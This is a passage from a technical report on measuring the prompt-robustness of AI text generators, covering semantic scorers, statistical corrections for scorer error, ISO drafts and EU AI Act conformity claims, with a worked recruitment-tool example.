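This is (0.096 − 0.02)/(0.40 − 0.02) = 0.20 for the loose cut-off and (0.27 − 0.15)/(0.75 − 0.15) = 0.20 for the strict one. The testers who disagreed now get the same answer, and both would conclude that the generator exceeds the limit.

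The correction fails when *d* and *a* are equal, because the scorer then flags changed and unchanged pairs equally often. The drift guard that Frias audited accepted every pair, so the measured failure rate would be zero for any generator. It would be reasonable to use similarity-based failure rates only for comparisons unless the tester has measured *d* and *a* on outputs from the system under test.

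Changing one word lowers BERTScore less in a long answer than in a short one, so even in a comparison, a wordier model can look more stable than it is. Two models should be ranked only if the scorer makes similar errors on both.

The draft puts no such restriction on entropy, though one is arguably more necessary there. It describes low entropy across a model's predictions as a sign of robustness. But even semantic entropy can be zero for both the original prompt and a version with a typo when the typo changes every answer.

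### The reference to ISO/IEC 23282

Under the draft's clause on performance drops, the tester measures robustness as the difference between a system's performance on normal inputs and its performance on perturbed or unfamiliar ones. The metrics have to suit the task, and for language tasks the draft refers to ISO/IEC 23282, another unfinished standard. The clause on comparing outputs directly has no such reference.

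Performance metrics usually compare each output with a reference answer, as in Amazon's test for summaries, not the original and perturbed outputs with each other. The comparisons with the reference still limit how similar or different the two outputs' embeddings can be. If the angle between the original output's embedding and the reference's is *A*, and the angle for the perturbed output is *B*, then the angle between the two outputs' embeddings is at least |*A* − *B*| and at most *A* + *B* (or 180 degrees, if that is smaller).

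If both outputs are 40 degrees from the reference (a cosine similarity of 0.77), the performance drop is zero, but the outputs could be as much as 80 degrees apart, with a similarity of only 0.17. If both are 10 degrees from the reference, they can be at most 20 degrees apart, with a similarity of at least 0.94. A small drop is therefore weak evidence that the outputs agree unless both are close to the reference. Even then, a high similarity doesn't guarantee the same meaning, as Frias's reversed instructions showed.

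The draft's version of the test is weaker than Amazon's in one respect. Amazon averages the absolute change for each prompt. The draft compares overall performance on the two sets of data, so improvements can cancel out losses, as they did in Tran's test with confusable words.

### What ISO/IEC 23282 contains

According to ISO (2026), ISO/IEC 23282 specifies how to evaluate the quality of a language system's results and sets requirements for implementing the metrics. It reached the Draft International Standard stage in 2026, and the comment period ended on 4 November. A European version is moving through the process in parallel.

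DIN (2026), the German standards institute, has published the draft's table of contents, which has general entries for embedding-based metrics, learned metrics and human evaluation. A later part assigns metrics to types of task, and its entry for sequence generation lists BLEU, ROUGE, perplexity, word and character error rates, BERTScore and COMET.

COMET is a learned metric for machine translation that predicts how people would rate a translation, given the source sentence and a reference translation. A robustness tester could replace the source with the prompt and the reference with the original answer, but the scores might not be meaningful because COMET was trained on translations. BERTScore is easier to reuse because it accepts any two texts, though the tester would still have to find a cut-off for this new purpose.

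No heading mentions entailment or robustness, although the text of a clause could cover either. The group of tasks on "semantics and meaning" includes tasks such as extracting terms and learning embeddings, but has no entry for deciding whether one text follows from another. Entailment scorers did much better than BERTScore on changed facts in Chen and Eger's tests, so a standard for comparing answers ought to include such scorers.

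The draft has separate entries for summarization, question answering, translation and "raw text generation", which is probably the closest match to an ordinary text generator. The "questions and dialogue" group contains only question answering and generating multimedia content from prompts. It has no separate entry for dialogue, so a chatbot's developer would have to combine guidance from several places.

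The most promising entry may be the one on paraphrase generation, which takes up about a page. A paraphrase should mean the same as its source, so evaluating one involves comparing two texts for equivalence. Any method in the entry would still need testing on answers to perturbed prompts, because these can differ by a missing warning or a changed dose, as deliberate paraphrases seldom do.

### Two projects at earlier stages

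ISO/PWI 24617-19 would define a markup language for recording similarity judgements about words, sentences, documents and vectors. ISO proposes it because datasets and programs store such scores in incompatible formats, which makes them hard to compare or trace. The standard would help an auditor identify which method produced a score. However, it prescribes no way to calculate similarity, normalize scores or evaluate the results, so testers would have to choose the scorer and cut-off themselves. It was still a preliminary work item in August 2026.

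ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8 is closer to the subject because it covers the quality of generative AI systems that take a text prompt and return text. According to ISO's summary, the document gives requirements and guidance on assessing these systems, including red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), and on interpreting and documenting the results. The summary doesn't mention robustness or the comparison of outputs. In June 2026 the project was at stage 20.00, an early point when ISO has registered it and a working group is preparing the text. Because the document builds on ISO/IEC 23282, it could inherit metrics designed for reference answers, unless the working group adds a method for comparing two outputs and a rule for setting the cut-off.

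## A robustness claim under the EU AI Act, worked through

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, legally requires "high-risk" AI systems to be robust, whereas following an ISO draft has no legal effect in itself. Suppose a provider (the Act's word for a company that puts a system on the market) sells a text generator that reads job applications and answers recruiters' questions, such as "Does this applicant have a valid forklift licence?" The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software among the high-risk uses, so this product would almost certainly count as high-risk. The provider wants to claim that at most 5% of perturbed prompts change the meaning of the answer.

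### What the Act asks for

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, especially those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. A recruiter's typo seems to be such an error. The provider must also declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used in the instructions for use.

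The article contains no numbers or metric, so the provider chose the 5% itself. Even a perfect measurement wouldn't show that 5% is appropriate when someone could lose a job because of a wrong answer.

Two other parts of the Act cover evidence in more detail. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. Annex IV, on technical documentation, requires the metrics used to measure robustness, signed and dated test reports, and an explanation of why the performance metrics are appropriate for the system. A provider that relies on a semantic scorer should therefore expect to justify its choice of scorer as well as its results.

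These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as recruitment, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for those uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The amending law lists the late preparation of standards among the problems it responds to.

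### Presumption of conformity and the missing standard

A harmonised standard turns legal requirements into technical specifications. European standards bodies write it at the European Commission's request, and the Commission reviews it before citing it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, the law presumes that a system that meets the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. According to the Commission, public authorities then have the burden of proving that the system doesn't comply. Using the standard is voluntary, but a provider that has no standard to follow must make its own case that its system complies.

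No harmonised standard for robustness exists yet. The standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, they announced that a small group would draft six of the most delayed texts and that texts could skip the final vote after a positive consultation. They aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

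The draft European standard prEN 18229-2 was originally titled "Accuracy and robustness". ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a record from Serbia's standards institute, shows that comments on a draft with that title closed on 6 January 2026. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, now lists Part 2 as "Transparency". Accuracy has moved to Part 4 and robustness to Part 5, so a provider that cites prEN 18229-2 as its robustness standard today would be citing the wrong draft. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* dates the start of the robustness project to 4 August 2026. DIN still lists Part 2 under its old title but describes it as a document on transparency.

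By October 2026, the Official Journal had cited only one standard under the AI Act, EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes as covering quality management systems. Following it supports a presumption about how the provider manages its work, but not about how often typos change the answers.

Part 5 may not settle the choice of scorer either. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the accuracy part as sector-neutral terminology, requirements and guidance. If the robustness part is equally general, it probably won't give a cut-off for comparing answers about job applicants. The ISO draft on statistical methods has no such cut-off, and it would have to be adopted as a European standard and cited in the Official Journal to create a presumption of conformity.

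The Act lets providers of recruitment tools carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so a provider's own test may be the only evidence for the 5% claim when the product goes on sale.

### How a 10% failure rate passes a 5% limit

Suppose that typos change the meaning of 10% of the generator's answers. The provider's scorer detects 20% of changed pairs and wrongly flags 1% of equivalent ones. Out of 1,000 pairs, it flags 20 of the 100 that changed meaning and 9 of the 900 that are equivalent. With 29 pairs flagged, the provider reports a failure rate of 2.9%, well within its own limit.

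The correction from the previous section, *p* = (*F* − *a*) / (*d* − *a*), recovers the true rate of (0.029 − 0.01)/(0.20 − 0.01) = 0.10. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

A generator could change the meaning of 21% of its answers before this scorer flagged 5% of pairs. To limit actual changes in meaning to 5%, the provider would have to set the limit on flagged pairs at just under 2%.

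### Zero failures in 300 tests

A provider might instead report that it tested 300 pairs and the scorer flagged none. If the scorer would flag 1% of pairs in the long run, the chance of no flags in 300 independent tests is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The provider can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the flagged rate is below about 1%. With no flags, this upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests.

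The bound applies to the rate of flags, and the limit it implies on the true rate of meaning changes depends on how many changes the scorer detects. If the scorer never raises a false alarm and detects 20% of changes, a flagged rate of up to 1% allows a true rate of up to 5%. If it detects only 5% of changes, the true rate could be as high as 20%. With a scorer like the deployed check that caught 0 of 56 changes, zero flags are compatible with almost any true rate. More tests would tighten the bound on flags but would not help the scorer detect the changes it misses.

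The 300 tests must also be independent. If the provider used 60 questions with five typos each, an answer that isn't flagged after one typo probably won't be flagged after the others. In the extreme case where all five typos always give the same result, the provider has effectively run 60 tests, and the bound on the flagged rate rises from 1% to about 5%.

### Uncertainty in the scorer's own error rates

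The correction above used exact values of *d* and *a*, but a provider has to estimate both from pairs that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes this uncertainty. They wrote it for language models that mark answers as correct or incorrect, but the mathematics is the same for a scorer that marks pairs as equivalent or changed. In the notation used here, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

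√( *F*(1 − *F*)/*n* + *p*² × *d*(1 − *d*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *p*)² × *a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₂ ) / (*d* − *a*),

where *n* is the number of test pairs, *m*₁ the number of labelled changed pairs and *m*₂ the number of labelled equivalent pairs.

Suppose the provider scored 1,000 test pairs and estimated the scorer's error rates from 200 labelled pairs, 100 changed in meaning and 100 equivalent. The scorer flagged 20 of the changed pairs and 1 of the equivalent ones.

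| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged share, no correction | 2.9% | 1.9% to 3.9% |
| Corrected, treating *d* and *a* as exact | 10% | 4.5% to 15.5% |
| Corrected, with uncertainty in *d* and *a* | 10% | 0% to 21.5% |

The uncorrected interval is the narrowest and doesn't contain the true rate. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true value, while theirs did about 95% of the time.

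The last interval is too wide to support or reject the 5% claim. Scoring more test pairs would hardly help, because even a million would leave a margin of about 10 percentage points either way. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, which was estimated from only 100 equivalent pairs, one of which was flagged. If the real rate were 2% instead of 1%, the corrected estimate would fall from 10% to 5%. The provider should therefore label many more equivalent pairs first.

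### When the correction breaks down

The formula divides by *d* − *a*, so it magnifies errors when the two rates are close. An error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes more than five points in the estimate when the difference is 0.19, and 50 points when it is 0.02.

Statisticians call this difference Youden's *J*. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting it with every corrected result and checking whether it differs between the models being compared. In one test, Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions. Its *J* was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3, and the interval for the second figure included zero, so it could tell right answers from wrong ones fairly well for Qwen but hardly at all for Gemma.

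Using one set of error rates for both models can reverse a comparison. In the biology test, a correction with shared rates gave a confidently negative difference in accuracy when the true difference was positive. In a simulation where *J* was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction was worse than no correction.

The recruitment provider could make the same mistake by borrowing error rates from another domain. Suppose its scorer detects 60% of changes in general-knowledge answers but only 20% in answers about job applicants. If the provider puts 0.60 into the formula, the flagged share of 2.9% gives an estimate of 3.2%, and the claim seems to hold even though the true rate is 10%. Updating the generator can also make previously measured error rates wrong, because a new version may write longer answers or make different kinds of mistakes.

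### Reading a random sample instead

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids dividing by *d* − *a*. People read a random sample of the test pairs, and the scorer's results on all the pairs adjust the answer:

estimate = *H* + *λ* × (*F*ₐₗₗ − *F*ᵣₑₐ𝒹).

*H* is the share of pairs in the sample that people found to be changed. *F*ₐₗₗ is the share of all scored pairs that the scorer flagged, and *F*ᵣₑₐ𝒹 is the share it flagged in the sample. The weight *λ* controls how much the scorer contributes, and a later version of the method sets *λ* to make the estimate as precise as possible.

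Suppose people read 300 pairs and find changes in 30 of them, or 10%. The scorer flagged 3.3% of those 300 pairs and 2.9% of all pairs. With a weight of 0.6, the estimate is 0.10 + 0.6 × (0.029 − 0.033), or about 9.7%.

A weak scorer makes little difference here, good or bad. For the scorer in this example, 0.6 is close to the best possible weight, and even with unlimited scored pairs the scorer shortens the interval by only 6% compared with human reading alone. A scorer that detected 90% of changes with the same false-alarm rate would shorten it by 55%.

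The two methods need different kinds of labelled pairs. Prediction-powered inference requires the human sample to have the same share of changed pairs as the test, apart from chance variation, so a provider can't fill the sample with artificial reversals. As Lee and colleagues point out, the Rogan–Gladen correction allows that share to differ, as long as *d* and *a* stay the same. A sample drawn at random from the test is easier to defend, because the provider doesn't have to argue that artificial errors are as hard to detect as real ones.

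Lee and colleagues also worked out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than using the same number of human labels directly on the test. By their formula, if the true failure rate is 5% and the scorer is equally accurate on both kinds of pair, the scorer must be right about 96% of the time, even with unlimited scored pairs. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chatbot answers, met the corresponding condition for that task. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, so a good scorer can save human work on a suitable task.

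### How laboratories validate a method

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing laboratories, requires a laboratory to validate any method that it developed itself or uses outside the method's intended scope. BERTScore's developers designed it to grade translations and captions, so using it to compare answers about job applicants would fall outside its intended scope.

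The standard lists characteristics that a laboratory may need to evaluate, and several have a close counterpart in semantic scoring.

| Characteristic | Testing water for lead | Comparing two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | Other metals don't affect the result | Rewording doesn't affect the result |
| Limit of detection | The smallest amount of lead the method can find | The smallest change the scorer can find, such as one digit in a long answer |
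| Bias | The method recovers only part of the lead | The scorer misses some changes and raises false alarms |
| Repeatability | The same sample gives the same reading | The same pair gets the same score |

A laboratory that finds no lead in a sample reports that the amount is below the detection limit, because its method can't show that there is none. A provider making the equivalent statement about a text generator would specify which changes of meaning the scorer can detect and how often it detects them.

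ISO/IEC 17025 also requires a laboratory that declares a product passes to document its decision rule and consider the risk of a wrong decision. To pass the generator, the recruitment provider could require either the estimate or the upper end of the interval to be at most 5%. The second rule is much safer for applicants because it makes it harder for the generator to pass when the test is small or badly designed.

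The comparison with laboratories is limited because a chemist can buy a reference sample with a known amount of lead, while people have to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, and they sometimes disagree. The provider would need written instructions for its labellers and a rule for settling disagreements.

### What would make the claim defensible

The provider should first state the scope, because "perturbed prompts" could mean anything from a double space to a complete rewording. A narrower scope might be English questions from recruiters that contain one or two typos and have only one correct answer. The provider should also send each original question twice to control for random variation.

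It should then fix the scorer's version, the cut-off, any instructions to a judge model and the maximum text length. If the scorer is a hosted language model, its owner may change or withdraw it. Keeping the outputs and the labelled pairs would let an authority repeat the comparison later, possibly with a better scorer.

The labelled pairs should come from the same kind of question as the test, with separate results for negation and numbers. Suppose the 100 labelled changes consist of 40 negations, 40 changed numbers and 20 others. The scorer detects 18 of the negations, one of the numbers and one of the others. Its detection rate is 20% overall but 2.5% for numbers. If typos changed numbers, such as years of experience, in 10% of answers and changed nothing else, the scorer would flag about 1.2% of pairs. The correction with *d* = 0.20 would then give an estimated true rate of about 0.8%.

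A better scorer can support the claim. Suppose it flags 180 of 200 labelled changes and 10 of 1,000 equivalent pairs, then flags 56 of 2,000 pairs in the test. The flagged share is 2.8%. The corrected estimate is 2.0%, with an interval of 1.0% to 3.1%, so the claim of "at most 5%" holds even at the upper end.

But if the true rate is 2%, people would have to read about 10,000 random pairs to find 200 real changes. The provider would probably write most of the changes deliberately instead, and the scorer might detect those more easily than real ones.

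Human review of the pairs that the scorer accepted is a good check on this. Suppose reviewers read 300 randomly chosen accepted pairs and find no changes in meaning. Even if all 56 flags were correct, the share of changed pairs is at most the flagged share plus the share the scorer missed, which comes to about 4.8% after allowing for sampling error in both. This bound doesn't use *d* or *a*, so it doesn't matter how realistic the artificial changes were. The same review would quickly expose the weak scorer, because about 25 of every 300 pairs it accepted would have changed meaning.

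Finally, the wording should name what the provider measured. A defensible version could read:

"We tested version 3.2 on 2,000 English questions from recruiters, with and without one or two typos. Our scorer flagged 2.8% of answer pairs as different in meaning. After correcting for the scorer's measured errors, we estimate that 2.0% differed in meaning (95% interval 1.0% to 3.1%). Reviewers read 300 of the accepted pairs and found no differences in meaning. We did not test paraphrased questions."

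The provider with the weak scorer could also truthfully report that its scorer flagged 2.9% of pairs and detects about one change in five. That statement would be much more informative than "at most 5%", though few customers would find it reassuring.

### Is an imperfect measure better than none?

Someone could object that these demands are unrealistic because no scorer is perfect, labelling is slow, and a provider that has to validate everything may decide not to measure at all. On this view, a cheap test that gives the same result every time is better than an unsupported assurance.

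The weak scorer is still useful. If an update doubled the true failure rate from 10% to 20%, the expected number of flags in 1,000 pairs would rise from 29 to 48, a larger increase than chance would usually produce. Developers would know that something had gone wrong, provided the update hadn't also changed the scorer's error rates. The flags also help developers find failures faster, since 20 of the 29 flagged pairs are real failures, compared with one in ten pairs picked at random.

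But a repeatable test can still support a false claim. The scorer would pass this generator every time, even when an auditor repeated the test with the same settings. As with the loose and strict cut-offs in the previous section, a provider with a better scorer could fail on the same answers. Customers or authorities who compared only the flagged shares would then favor the provider with the worse scorer.

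Using the flags to guide repairs can make the number even less reliable. If the developers fix the 20 failures the scorer found but none of the 80 it missed, the scorer will flag only its false alarms, about 1% of pairs. Correcting that figure with the old detection rate gives an estimated true rate of about zero, when the real rate is still 8%.

A provider that can't afford a full validation can still have people read a random sample of answer pairs. If they judge 59 pairs correctly and find no change of meaning, that alone supports, with 95% confidence, the claim that meaning changes in at most 5% of pairs. If meaning changed in 10% of pairs, the chance of finding no changes in 59 would be only 0.2%.
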